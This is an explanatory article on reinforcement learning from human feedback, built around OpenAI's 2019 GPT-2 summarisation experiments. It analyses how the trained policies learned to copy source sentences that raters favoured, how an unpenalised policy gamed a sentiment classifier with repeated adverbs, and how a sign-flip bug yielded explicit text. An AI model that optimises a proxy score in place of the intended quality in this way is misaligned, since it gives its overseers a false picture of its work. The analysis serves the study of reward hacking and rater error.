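# Labeler-preference failure in RLHF and the case of the copied summaries

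## Training a language model on human comparisons

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts by paying people to pick the best of several candidate summaries. Those people preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the models learned to copy. OpenAI's own researchers did not share this preference, according to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

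The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge samples of a model's output, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model until its output scores well with the second. The method suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. For example, no short program can check whether a summary is good, but most readers will prefer one when they see two side by side. Earlier work had learned rewards this way in Atari games and simulated robotics, and the 2019 experiments were an attempt to apply the method to natural language.

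RLHF later became widely known through ChatGPT and is still in use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (online as the RLHF Book) describes it as one part of "post-training", the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check.

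### From a rater's choice to a score

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the full technical account of the OpenAI experiments, which began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Given an input text $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible output text $y$, calculated one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the paper's notation, $\rho(y|x)$ is this probability under the *base policy*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability under the *policy*, the model being trained. The two are identical at first.

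The first step is to collect judgements. The system draws an input, such as a news article, samples four outputs $y_0, y_1, y_2, y_3$ from the model, and shows them with the article to a *rater* (called a "labeler" or "annotator" in many papers). The rater picks the best of the four, and $b$ denotes that choice. The main summarisation models used 60,000 such choices. Two simpler tasks, in which the model continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, needed only 5,000.

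Most of a rater's effort goes into reading the article, so Ziegler and colleagues had raters compare four summaries per article instead of two. They asked raters to choose one summary because rating each had caused problems. In an earlier version of the task, raters scored summaries from 1 to 10, but two good raters often used the scale differently, and raters' scores drifted as the model's output changed during training. Choosing avoids these problems but provides less information, since it shows which summary won but not by how much or why.

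The second step uses the choices to train a *reward model*, a network $r(x, y)$ that takes an input and an output and returns a single number. It starts as a copy of the base policy, because it also has to process language, but has a new final layer that produces a score instead of a next token. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of part of the 2019 work, reports that OpenAI's code takes the score from the last token of the sequence, so the whole output receives one score.

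Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices. To get from scores to a prediction, Ziegler and colleagues use a *softmax*: raise $e$ to the power of each of the four scores, then divide each result by the sum of all four. This gives four positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as the predicted probabilities that a rater will choose each output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output the rater in fact chose, averaged over the dataset:

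$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, $y_b$ is the chosen output, and the sum runs over all four candidates. (Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. Minimising it in that form would reward bad predictions, so the sign has to be there.)

Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the rater picks the first output, the loss on that example is 0.49. If the rater picks the second, the loss is 1.49, and training will push the second output's score up and the others down.

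With only two candidates the same formula becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 and, according to Lambert, still the basis of the most common kind of reward model. It supposes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

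$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's follow-up to the 2019 work, used this two-way form, with the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ and the minus sign in place.

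The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. The score difference that best fits the data is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one summary over the other. If 60% of raters prefer summary A and 40% prefer summary B, the best fit puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, whatever the raters' reasons. The choice $b$ is the only human judgement that enters the loss. The designers' own idea of a good summary can affect the result only through the instructions, examples and quality checks that shape what raters choose.

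### Training the policy on the score

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes small changes to the policy that raise the probability of high-scoring outputs and lower that of low-scoring ones. The 2019 experiments ran this loop for two million outputs but used only 60,000 human choices, so nearly all of the policy's feedback came from the reward model.

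PPO did not work on the bare score but on a penalised reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an output, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the base policy give that output. If training has not changed the output's probability, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. If the current policy is ten times as likely to produce the output, the logarithm is about 2.3, which is multiplied by $\beta$ to give the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for news articles and $0.03$ for Reddit posts, so a tenfold increase lowered the reward by 0.23 for articles and 0.07 for posts. These penalties were small relative to the ordinary spread of scores, because they had rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the base policy's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

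The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the policy from the base policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a handful of outputs and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where there is some reason to trust the reward model's scores. In the two style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because raters judged only the style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

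The researchers also tried training without the KL penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The policy produced strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks that no reader would call a story, and the classifier rated them 99.97% positive. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, which means optimising a learned score past the point where it is meaningful. A KL penalty remains the most popular safeguard against it, and most RLHF systems use one as of 2026, according to the RLHF Book. However, the penalty only measures distance from the base policy, so it barely penalises a bad habit that the base policy already had to some degree.

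An optional fourth step is to keep collecting raters' choices during training. As the policy changes, its outputs come to differ from those the raters saw, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected more choices on samples from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. They call this *online* data collection. In the *offline* version, raters see only samples from the original model. Offline collection was enough for the style tasks, but Ziegler and colleagues got their best summarisation results online. Stiennon and colleagues later used an approach between the two, alternating between collecting large batches of human comparisons and retraining.

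### Summaries and how researchers score them

An *extractive* summary consists of passages taken word for word from the source, while an *abstractive* summary restates the content in new words. Copied sentences are usually faithful to the source but may miss its main point. A paraphrase can be shorter and better organised, but it gives the writer more chances to make mistakes. Much of the research on summarisation before 2019 was about how to let a model copy some material and still write the rest in its own words.

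The usual automatic measure is ROUGE, which counts how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a *reference summary* that a person wrote for the same text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. ROUGE is quick to compute and repeatable, but only loosely related to quality, since a good summary in different words scores badly. Stiennon and colleagues found that when two summaries came from models trained only to imitate reference summaries, raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, that figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. This weakness is a large part of the case for learning a reward from people.

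*Lead-3* is a baseline that uses the first three sentences of the source as the summary. It involves no learning, but it is hard to beat on news because reporters tend to put the main facts at the top. In the 2019 tests on CNN and Daily Mail articles, lead-3 averaged 31.6 across the three ROUGE measures, compared with 31.1 for a GPT-2 trained directly on the reference summaries. On Reddit posts, the two scored nearly the same, at 11.8 and 11.9.

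### Two sources of error

A policy trained in this way can go wrong even when PPO works perfectly, because the score it maximises may differ from what the designers wanted. The difference has two parts. Let *intended quality* be the standard by which the designers wanted outputs judged, whether or not they ever wrote it down. Let *rater preference* be the probability that a rater from the actual pool, under the actual working conditions, picks one output over another. Then

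$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{learned reward} - \text{intended quality} ={}& (\text{learned reward} - \text{rater preference}) \\
&+ (\text{rater preference} - \text{intended quality})
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is the reward model's error, and the second is the raters' error. Stiennon and colleagues warn that the reward model represents rater preferences imperfectly because it has limited capacity and learns from a small, narrow set of comparisons. They separately attribute the problem with the 2019 summaries to a mismatch between the quality the researchers had in mind and what the raters evaluated. Lambert makes the same observation in lecture slides from 2026, calling reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

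The equation as written subtracts different kinds of quantities. A reward is a number on an arbitrary scale, a rater preference is a probability, and intended quality may exist only in the designers' heads. The Bradley-Terry model offers a common scale, the probability that one summary is chosen over another. For two summaries of the same article, A and B, the reward model's scores imply that A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Rater preference is the rate at which the rater pool actually chooses A, and intended quality is the rate at which careful judges would choose A if they applied the designers' standard.

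Suppose summary A copies its sentences from the article and summary B rewords them well. The reward model gives A a 72% chance of winning, raters choose A 70% of the time, and careful judges would choose it 40% of the time. The total error is 32 percentage points, 2 from the reward model and 30 from the raters. More comparisons from the same raters, or a larger reward model, could remove the 2 points, but the 30 would remain.

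*Labeler-preference failure* occurs when the policy scores highly on a reward model that predicts raters' preferences well, but the main error is that those preferences depart from the intended quality. *Reward-model exploitation* can occur when the main error is instead in the reward model's predictions, and the policy finds outputs that score highly but that the raters would reject.

The two brackets can also have opposite signs. If the reward model in the example had given A only a 55% chance, it would have predicted the raters less accurately, with an estimate 15 points too low, but it would have been closer to the designers' 40%. Predicting the raters more accurately therefore improves the reward model only to the extent that the raters are right.

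A tired rater who clicks at random pulls the observed preference rate towards an even split, which weakens the signal without favouring any particular kind of summary. *Systematic rater bias*, in which many raters err in the same direction, is more harmful because the reward model can learn the bias as readily as any other pattern in the comparisons.

Intended quality is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Researchers usually use their own judgement as a stand-in, but they often disagree with each other. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs, two of them made the same choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A gap of a few points between raters and researchers could therefore be noise, so a claim of labeler-preference failure needs a large gap in the same direction across many examples. Those examples should include outputs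 from both the base policy and the trained policy, because a reward model can match the raters closely on the text it learned from but poorly on the text the trained policy produces.

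## The 2019 summarisation models that copied their input

In the OpenAI experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had raters compare the trained summarisers with the original GPT-2, human-written summaries, and lead-3, which copies a text's first three sentences. They also measured how much each model copied and checked a small number of summaries for accuracy themselves.

### Tasks, models and labels

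The news articles came from a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories, in which the reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that each site published with its stories. The Reddit posts came from a dataset called TL;DR, named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that Reddit users put before a summary of their own post. The dataset uses these summaries as its references, and some posters wrote theirs carelessly. One reference, for a long post about a singer, reads in full: "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

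The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and let GPT-2 continue for up to 75 tokens. That cue is enough to make the original GPT-2 ("zero-shot" in the paper) attempt a summary with no further training. The *supervised* model learned to imitate the reference summaries. The *feedback-only* models were trained from the original GPT-2 by reinforcement learning on human choices, with no reference summaries. The *combined* model learned from the references first and then had the same reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues trained feedback-only models with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, where a label is one rater's choice among four summaries. Their main results are for 60,000 labels.

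The labels came from Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data, usually within about 30 minutes of a request. Speed mattered because the system collected labels while the policy was training. Before the policy produced its $n$-th output, the system needed at least

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, and training paused if there were fewer. Here $N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before reinforcement learning began, $N_r$ is the final total, and $N_\pi$ is the two million outputs of the full run. The squared term moves the requests towards the start. Halfway through the run, three quarters of the labels still owed at the beginning had to be in, so most of the data describes summaries from the first half of training.

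The 60,000 labels also include repeats. To measure agreement, the system sent 5% of its queries to five raters each, so the labels cover roughly 50,000 different sets of summaries.

The two style tasks, continuing fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive way, went much more smoothly. After training on 5,000 labels, all on the original model's outputs, the new models beat the original on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. More labels made no clear difference, as the 5,000-label models won 48% and 47% of the time against models trained on 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a pretrained language model can already learn to tell positive text from negative after a few examples.

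They also ran a version of the happiness task in which the sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon product reviews, acted as the rater and always picked the continuation it scored highest. The true reward was therefore known exactly. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a smaller GPT-2 optimised this reward nearly as well as if it had trained on the classifier's scores directly. The method can therefore recover a target from choices alone, provided the rater applies that target consistently.

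In one happiness run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to produce the text raters liked least while still writing fluent English. The instructions had told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. It had learned the raters' standard accurately but applied it in reverse. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

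### How much the models copied

OpenAI published the percentage of sentences in each kind of summary that do not appear in the source text:

| Kind of summary | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Feedback-only, 60,000 labels | 2.5 | 29.0 |
| Supervised | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| Combined, 60,000 labels | 69.6 | 94.0 |

The feedback-only model copied about 98% of its news sentences and 71% of its Reddit sentences whole from the source. The original GPT-2, from which it was trained, copied 8% and 4%. Ziegler and colleagues had not built a copying mechanism into the network, so the copying came from the training.

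The combined model went through the same reinforcement learning but copied far fewer sentences (30% for news and 6% for Reddit), so the starting model had a large effect on how much the final model copied. These rates were still about double the supervised model's 16% and 3%.

These percentages ignore punctuation and capital letters, but a sentence with even one changed word counts as new. For example, the supervised model's summary of a story about Google's new phone service repeats most of a long sentence from the article but has "announced" where the article has "revealed", so the sentence counts as new. The supervised and combined models probably copied more than the table suggests, and the gap between them and the feedback-only model is somewhat smaller than it looks, though still very large.

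### What the models skipped

To see whether the models copied from the start of the source, Ziegler and colleagues counted how often a summary began with the same three words as its source. The feedback-only model's summaries did so for 77.6% of news articles and 28.3% of Reddit posts. Since 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries were copied, many of them must have come from further down the post.

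They then looked only at texts with an uninformative opening, or *preamble*. For Reddit, these were posts that began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". For news, they were articles with a colon in the first three words, such as those that open with a label like "Winner:". The feedback-only model copied these openings only 1.4% of the time for news and 0.2% for Reddit, which is why the paper calls the models "smart copiers".

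It is hard to say how smart the trained model's copying was, because the original GPT-2 also skipped preambles. GPT-2 copied the first three words of 10.4% of all news articles but only 1.0% of those with a preamble. On Reddit, the rates were 1.3% and zero. Training made the model seven times as likely to copy the opening of a news article, but not noticeably more likely to copy a preamble. The trained model's rate on news articles with preambles was 1.4%, and with 297 such articles in the test, that is about four articles compared with GPT-2's three.

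A reward model that recognised preambles as useless could produce that pattern, but so could a cruder one that gave high scores to any copied text. The cruder model would be enough because the original GPT-2 hardly ever began a summary with a preamble, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy produces. Ziegler and colleagues concede that they could not show their reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than rewarding copying.

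### Three texts and their summaries

The paper includes random samples from each model. One of the summarised articles is about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental solar-powered plane. Bad weather had stretched its overnight stop in China to two and a half weeks. According to the reference summary, the plane is stuck in China while attempting the first fuel-free trip round the world, and the project is meant to prove the power of renewable energy.

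The original GPT-2's summary is a single sentence about weather keeping the plane in China for two weeks. The supervised model's summary covers the weather, the departure from Abu Dhabi and the aim of promoting renewable energy. The feedback-only model's summary consists of the article's first two sentences, word for word.

The combined model wrote the longest summary and made a small mistake of a kind common in the paraphrasing models. In the article, two pilots, Bertrand Piccard and Andre Borschberg, take turns flying the single-seater, and elsewhere the article mentions a team of more than 60 people. The model merged these facts, so in its summary the whole team appears to take turns flying.

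Copying worked well for this article because its first two sentences contain the main facts. A sensible reader could prefer those sentences to every other summary listed, including the reference.

A boxing story in the same set of samples shows how copying can leave out important details. Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao were preparing to fight in Las Vegas on May 2. Mayweather had released pictures of himself apparently lifting a weight with his head, and the actor Mark Wahlberg had visited Pacquiao. The reference summary includes all of this. The feedback-only model copied the story's first two sentences, which report that both men were training hard and that Mayweather was as well known for his extravagant lifestyle as for his unbeaten record. The copied summary is accurate but omits the date, the pictures and the visit.

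Accuracy is supposed to be copying's strength, but copying can also make a summary inaccurate. In one Reddit post, a user argued that nobody yet knew why some voting machines had shown the wrong totals, and gave a made-up example in which a machine recorded 120 votes and officials reported 100. The feedback-only model copied the example but left out the "E.g." in front of it, so the invented numbers read as a report of what had happened. The summary also omitted the user's argument.

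### Accuracy and ROUGE

Two of the study's measurements do not depend on Scale's raters. One is ROUGE, the word-overlap score. For the other, an accuracy check, the researchers read 30 summaries of each kind from each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported. They had labelled outputs themselves throughout the project because they could trust one another to do it honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing their own judgements and did so only for this check.

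| Kind of summary | ROUGE, news | ROUGE, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Feedback-only, 60,000 labels | 28.7 | 11.2 | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised | 31.1 | 11.9 | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Combined, 60,000 labels | 31.6 | 12.5 | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Lead-3 | 31.6 | 11.8 | – | – |

(The ROUGE columns average ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.)

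The accuracy counts are the best argument for the copying model. The supervised model paraphrased and often made errors, such as swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into a claim the article never made. On Reddit, about three quarters of its summaries contained something the post did not support. The feedback-only model mostly avoided such errors because a sentence copied whole from an article is usually still true.

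With only 30 texts, a count of 26 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 95%, and a count of 8 with 14% to 44%. The sample shows that the copier was more accurate than the supervised model, but it is too small to rank the supervised and combined models. (Ziegler and colleagues give the copier's accuracy as 90% and 95% in their text, but their counts give 87% for Reddit and 97% for news.) The researchers must also often have known which model they were reading, since a copied summary is easy to recognise.

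The feedback-only model scored lower on ROUGE than the supervised model on both datasets, partly because the supervised model had trained on a very large number of reference summaries and ROUGE measures resemblance to such summaries. Copying does not in itself lower the score. Lead-3 only copies, yet it tied for the highest score in the table on news. According to the paper's text, only the combined model ever beat lead-3, but in its table the supervised model is also narrowly ahead of lead-3 on ROUGE-L for both datasets and on ROUGE-1 for Reddit.

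A developer who looked only at ROUGE would therefore have picked the combined model without learning that the feedback-only model was copying, while one who looked only at the raters' verdicts would have picked the feedback-only model.

### What the raters preferred

For each pair of systems, Ziegler and colleagues drew 1,024 texts from the test set, summarised each one with both systems, and asked three raters which summary was better. The system with at least two votes won that text. The table gives the percentage of texts that the feedback-only model and lead-3 won against each opponent.

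| Opponent | Feedback-only, news | Feedback-only, Reddit | Lead-3, news | Lead-3, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 91 | 96 | – | – |
| Supervised | 80 | 97 | 89 | 97 |
| Combined | 74 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Reference summaries | 84 | 96 | 89 | 97 |
| Lead-3 | 40 | 45 | – | – |

Taking the majority vote of three raters makes a preference look stronger than it is in any one rater. If each rater independently chose the copied summary 88% of the time, the majority would choose it about 96% of the time. A majority result of 84% corresponds to individual raters choosing it about 75% of the time. These conversions wrongly assume that every text is equally easy to judge, but they give a better idea of the rater preference that the reward model would have been trained on.

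The wins over the original GPT-2 and the supervised model confirm that the policy had learned to produce what these raters chose, but they are poor evidence of quality. Scale supplied the raters for both training and testing, and they worked from the same instructions both times. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. If raters wrongly rewarded a behaviour during training, raters in the test would favour it too.

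The feedback-only model's losses to lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences, are more revealing. The model was trained with 60,000 human labels and two million practice outputs, and it could pick sentences from anywhere in the text. If the raters had valued its skill in choosing sentences, it should have beaten lead-3, at least on Reddit, where people often take a while to get to the point. Instead, raters preferred its summaries for 45% of Reddit posts and 40% of news articles.

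The raters' ranking also follows the amount of copying. Lead-3, which copies everything, beat the feedback-only model narrowly, the combined model by more, and the supervised model by more still. This alone does not show that raters were rewarding copying, because the systems that copied most were also the most accurate. Raters who cared only about accuracy would have ranked the models in much the same order.

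The reference summaries make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. They contain almost no copied sentences, and OpenAI's researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. If the researchers were right, raters looking for accuracy had no reason to reject these summaries, yet the raters preferred the feedback-only model's summary for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues found this the most worrying result in the comparison.

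Copying is a less serious failure for news than it first appears. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison with raters they had trained more closely. These raters also preferred lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, to the reference summaries, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Lead-3's summaries were about 50% longer, which raised their scores, but lead-3 was still slightly ahead, at 5.68, after adjusting for length.

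The researchers then looked through 143 of these judgements and examined the 20 in which lead-3 had won by three points or more. In 13, the reference omitted one of the article's key points, often because the news sites had written their highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 references contained information that was not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged reasonably, which is hard to reconcile with the favourable view of the references in OpenAI's 2019 post. Careful judges might well have chosen the copied news summary over the reference on many articles, so rater error cannot explain all of the 84%.

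That defence does not apply to Reddit, where Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying rules did poorly with their own raters. They also used their reward models, trained on those raters' choices, to compare the reference summaries with lead-3. The smaller model scored the reference higher 63% of the time and the larger one 56%. In the 2019 test, the reference had won 3% of the time.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from a reward model and the other from a majority vote, and the 2020 data was cleaner. Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which would have excluded the one about the singer. Better references must explain some of the rise from 3% to more than half, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The Reddit comparison is therefore the best evidence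 in the study that the 2019 raters applied a different standard from the one its designers intended.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The comparisons between models trained on different amounts of data are erratic. On Reddit, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model on 79% of posts but beat the 30,000-label model on only 40%. On news, it beat the 30,000-label model 62% of the time but beat the 15,000-label model only 47% of the time. Taken at face value, these results make 30,000 labels the best amount for Reddit and 15,000 the best for news.

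The likelier explanation is variation between training runs, since two runs with identical settings can produce quite different results. Repeating runs with paid raters was expensive, so Ziegler and colleagues could not measure how much of each result was due to chance. Sampling error cannot be the explanation, because with 1,024 test texts it is only about 1.6 percentage points, and 40% is ten points from an even split.

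The same doubt applies to the benefit of collecting labels during training. Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that the online model beat the offline model 71% of the time on Reddit, but their results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news. The table's figures are safer to use because they come with a stated number of texts and voting method. The online model also scored three ROUGE points higher on news, though the researchers say this gain may be largely noise.

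Differences of ten or fifteen points between two trained models are therefore weak evidence. Copying rose by far more than that on both datasets, from 8% to 98% of news sentences and from 4% to 71% of Reddit sentences.

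## Why the raters chose copied summaries

The raters in the 2019 experiments had half a page of instructions and some worked examples. For Reddit posts, the instructions asked them to read the text and select the best summary. A good summary was useful, stated the text's important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information not in the text. For news articles, the instructions also listed as a fault any quotation that did not match the article word for word. Ziegler and colleagues also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

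A summary made of whole copied sentences can hardly have either of the listed faults, because it adds nothing and copies the wording exactly. It can still miss the main point, or open with "he" without saying who he is, but raters had to judge for themselves how much those weaknesses mattered. The instructions did not tell raters to penalise copying, prefer rewording or aim for a particular length. According to the paper's main text, raters were also told to penalise redundancy, but the printed instructions contain no such rule.

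The style tasks were easier to specify than summarization. Raters on the happiness task applied a single standard, choosing "the most positive and happy continuation". Raters of summaries had to decide whether a small error was worse than a missing point, usually among four flawed summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard to do consistently themselves.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences, and because these were true, raters rewarded them and reinforcement learning made them more common. On this account, the raters followed their instructions, and copying was the safest way to satisfy them.

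The other explanation is that raters looked for copying itself. A rater can check a copied sentence just by recognising the words, whereas checking a paraphrase means finding the relevant passage and comparing its meaning with the summary, claim by claim. OpenAI described the resulting rule as "if the summary copies, then select it" and supposed that raters followed it to work quickly. Neither the paper nor the post reports how long raters took or how they explained their choices, so the shortcut is inferred from the results.

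Both explanations could be partly right. Looking for copied text is a reasonable accuracy check when most of the alternatives contain made-up details, as the original GPT-2's summaries did. It fails when the alternative is an accurate paraphrase, so the human-written reference summaries are the important test.

A simple calculation shows how far accuracy alone could take the copied summaries. Imagine a rater who picks the accurate summary when only one of the two is accurate, and otherwise tosses a coin. If a fraction $f$ of the copying model's summaries and a fraction $g$ of its opponent's are accurate, the copying model wins with probability

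$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - g).$$

The researchers checked 30 copied Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, so $f$ is about 0.87. Even if every Reddit reference were inaccurate ($g = 0$), the copying model would win only 93% of the time, but it won 96%. If the copying model were always accurate, at most 8% of the Reddit references could be accurate. For news, the observed 84% win rate would require about seven in ten references to contain an unsupported claim. The researchers did not count errors in the references, but they described the references as accurate, which is incompatible with either figure.

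The same calculation also works for the other models, whose errors the researchers did count. It predicts that the copying model should win between 65% and 88% of the time, depending on the opponent and dataset. In all six cases, the copying model did better than predicted, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Each accuracy count covers only 30 summaries, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The largest gap, against the supervised model on Reddit, is more than three times its standard error.

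So the copied summaries had some advantage besides accuracy, which may have been their length rather than the copying itself. The researchers cut the model summaries at a line break between 55 and 75 tokens before showing them to raters, while a Reddit user's own summary could be a few words long. A longer summary can cover more of the post. Length could explain some of the wins over the references, but not the wins over the supervised model, whose summaries had the same length limits.

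### How often raters and researchers agreed

More direct evidence comes from the queries that Scale sent to five raters each. After collecting the data, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 of these queries from each of two tasks, happiness and Reddit summaries, and had two of the paper's authors answer all of them. The table gives the percentage of the time that two people chose the same one of four outputs.

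| Who is compared | Happiness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessers | 25 | 25 |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2 | 46 ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5 | 38 ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5 | 61 ± 5 |

(The paper's section on labelling gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters. According to its own table, those are the figures for pairs of raters. The slip makes the Reddit data look closer to the researchers' standard than the happiness data, when the reverse is true.)

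Random carelessness lowers agreement by a predictable amount. Suppose raters share the researchers' standard but apply it only a fraction $q$ of the time and guess otherwise. Agreement between a researcher and a rater will then exceed chance by $q$ times as much as agreement between two researchers does. For two raters the factor is $q^2$, because both have to be applying the standard.

On the happiness task, two researchers agreed 37 points more often than chance, and a researcher and a rater agreed 19 points more often, so $q$ is about 0.51. Two raters should then agree about 10 points more often than chance, or 35% of the time. They agreed 38% of the time, so carelessness explains the happiness data fairly well.

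It does not explain the Reddit data. There the two gaps are 36 and 13 points, $q$ is about 0.36, and two raters should agree only 30% of the time, but they agreed 46%. The raters must have shared something that the researchers did not, such as a habit of looking for the same feature.

The table suggests that the raters shared a habit but does not prove it. The error bars are about one standard error for 100 queries. If the true agreement between researchers and raters were 48%, two standard errors above the measured value, the predicted agreement between two raters would rise to 40%, still short of the measured 46%. But the prediction also assumes that raters guess equally often on every post. They may instead have all applied the researchers' standard to easy posts and all guessed on hard ones, in which case they should agree with one another as often as they agree with researchers. The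 measured difference is 8 points with a standard error of about 5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about 7% of the time.

The exercise also does not show that the habit was choosing copies. All 100 Reddit queries used outputs from the original GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of its sentences whole. If its summaries averaged three sentences, only roughly a third of the sets of four would have contained a copied sentence. Raters may also have favoured summaries that stayed close to the post's wording without copying it exactly. Repeating the exercise on news and on outputs from the trained model, where copying was very common, would have been more informative, but the paper reports neither.

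### Quality control by agreement

Scale had a system for removing bad raters. It first used the instructions to teach the task to a small group of trusted raters. These raters judged many outputs from the original GPT-2, and the cases where several of them agreed became benchmark questions. Scale then mixed these into its freelancers' work, estimated how reliable each freelancer was, and dropped those who did badly. It also occasionally compared answers with a small number of labels from the researchers.

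This system is good at catching people who click at random. It may be much worse at catching a shortcut that the trusted raters also use, since freelancers pass by matching their answers. Ziegler and colleagues do not make this argument, and nobody has published the benchmark questions, so what follows is inference.

Suppose Scale keeps a question only if three trusted raters agree, and all three pick a copied summary whenever they see exactly one. They will then agree on every question of that kind. On questions with no copied summary, if each rater has a 60% chance of picking the most popular option and is equally likely to pick any of the others, all three will agree only about 22% of the time. Questions with one copied summary would therefore be more than four times as likely to enter the benchmark, and a freelancer who preferred a good paraphrase on those questions would be marked wrong.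 Freelancers who did this often enough would lose the job, while those who picked the copied summary would stay.

The effect may have been smaller than this. The researchers' examples helped the trusted raters, and the occasional checks against the researchers' labels would have discouraged any shortcut the raters shared. Copied sentences were also rare in the outputs Scale used to build the benchmark. But that rarity also weakened the benchmark, because it must have contained few direct choices between a copied summary and a good paraphrase, where the raters and the researchers are supposed to have differed.

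The benchmark also became less useful as training went on. At the start, benchmark questions looked like all the others because all the outputs came from the original GPT-2. Once training had changed the policy's outputs, a freelancer could in principle have recognized the benchmark questions and answered them more carefully.

The speed of data collection made these problems harder to fix. Scale was assessing its raters while they worked, so by the time it identified a poor one, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Drops in data quality often became apparent only after a training run had finished. Even the offline experiments used the fast system, because the researchers had expected to need online collection. The task was also ambiguous. Two researchers disagreed on about 39% of Reddit queries, so a few odd answers were weak evidence that a rater was careless.

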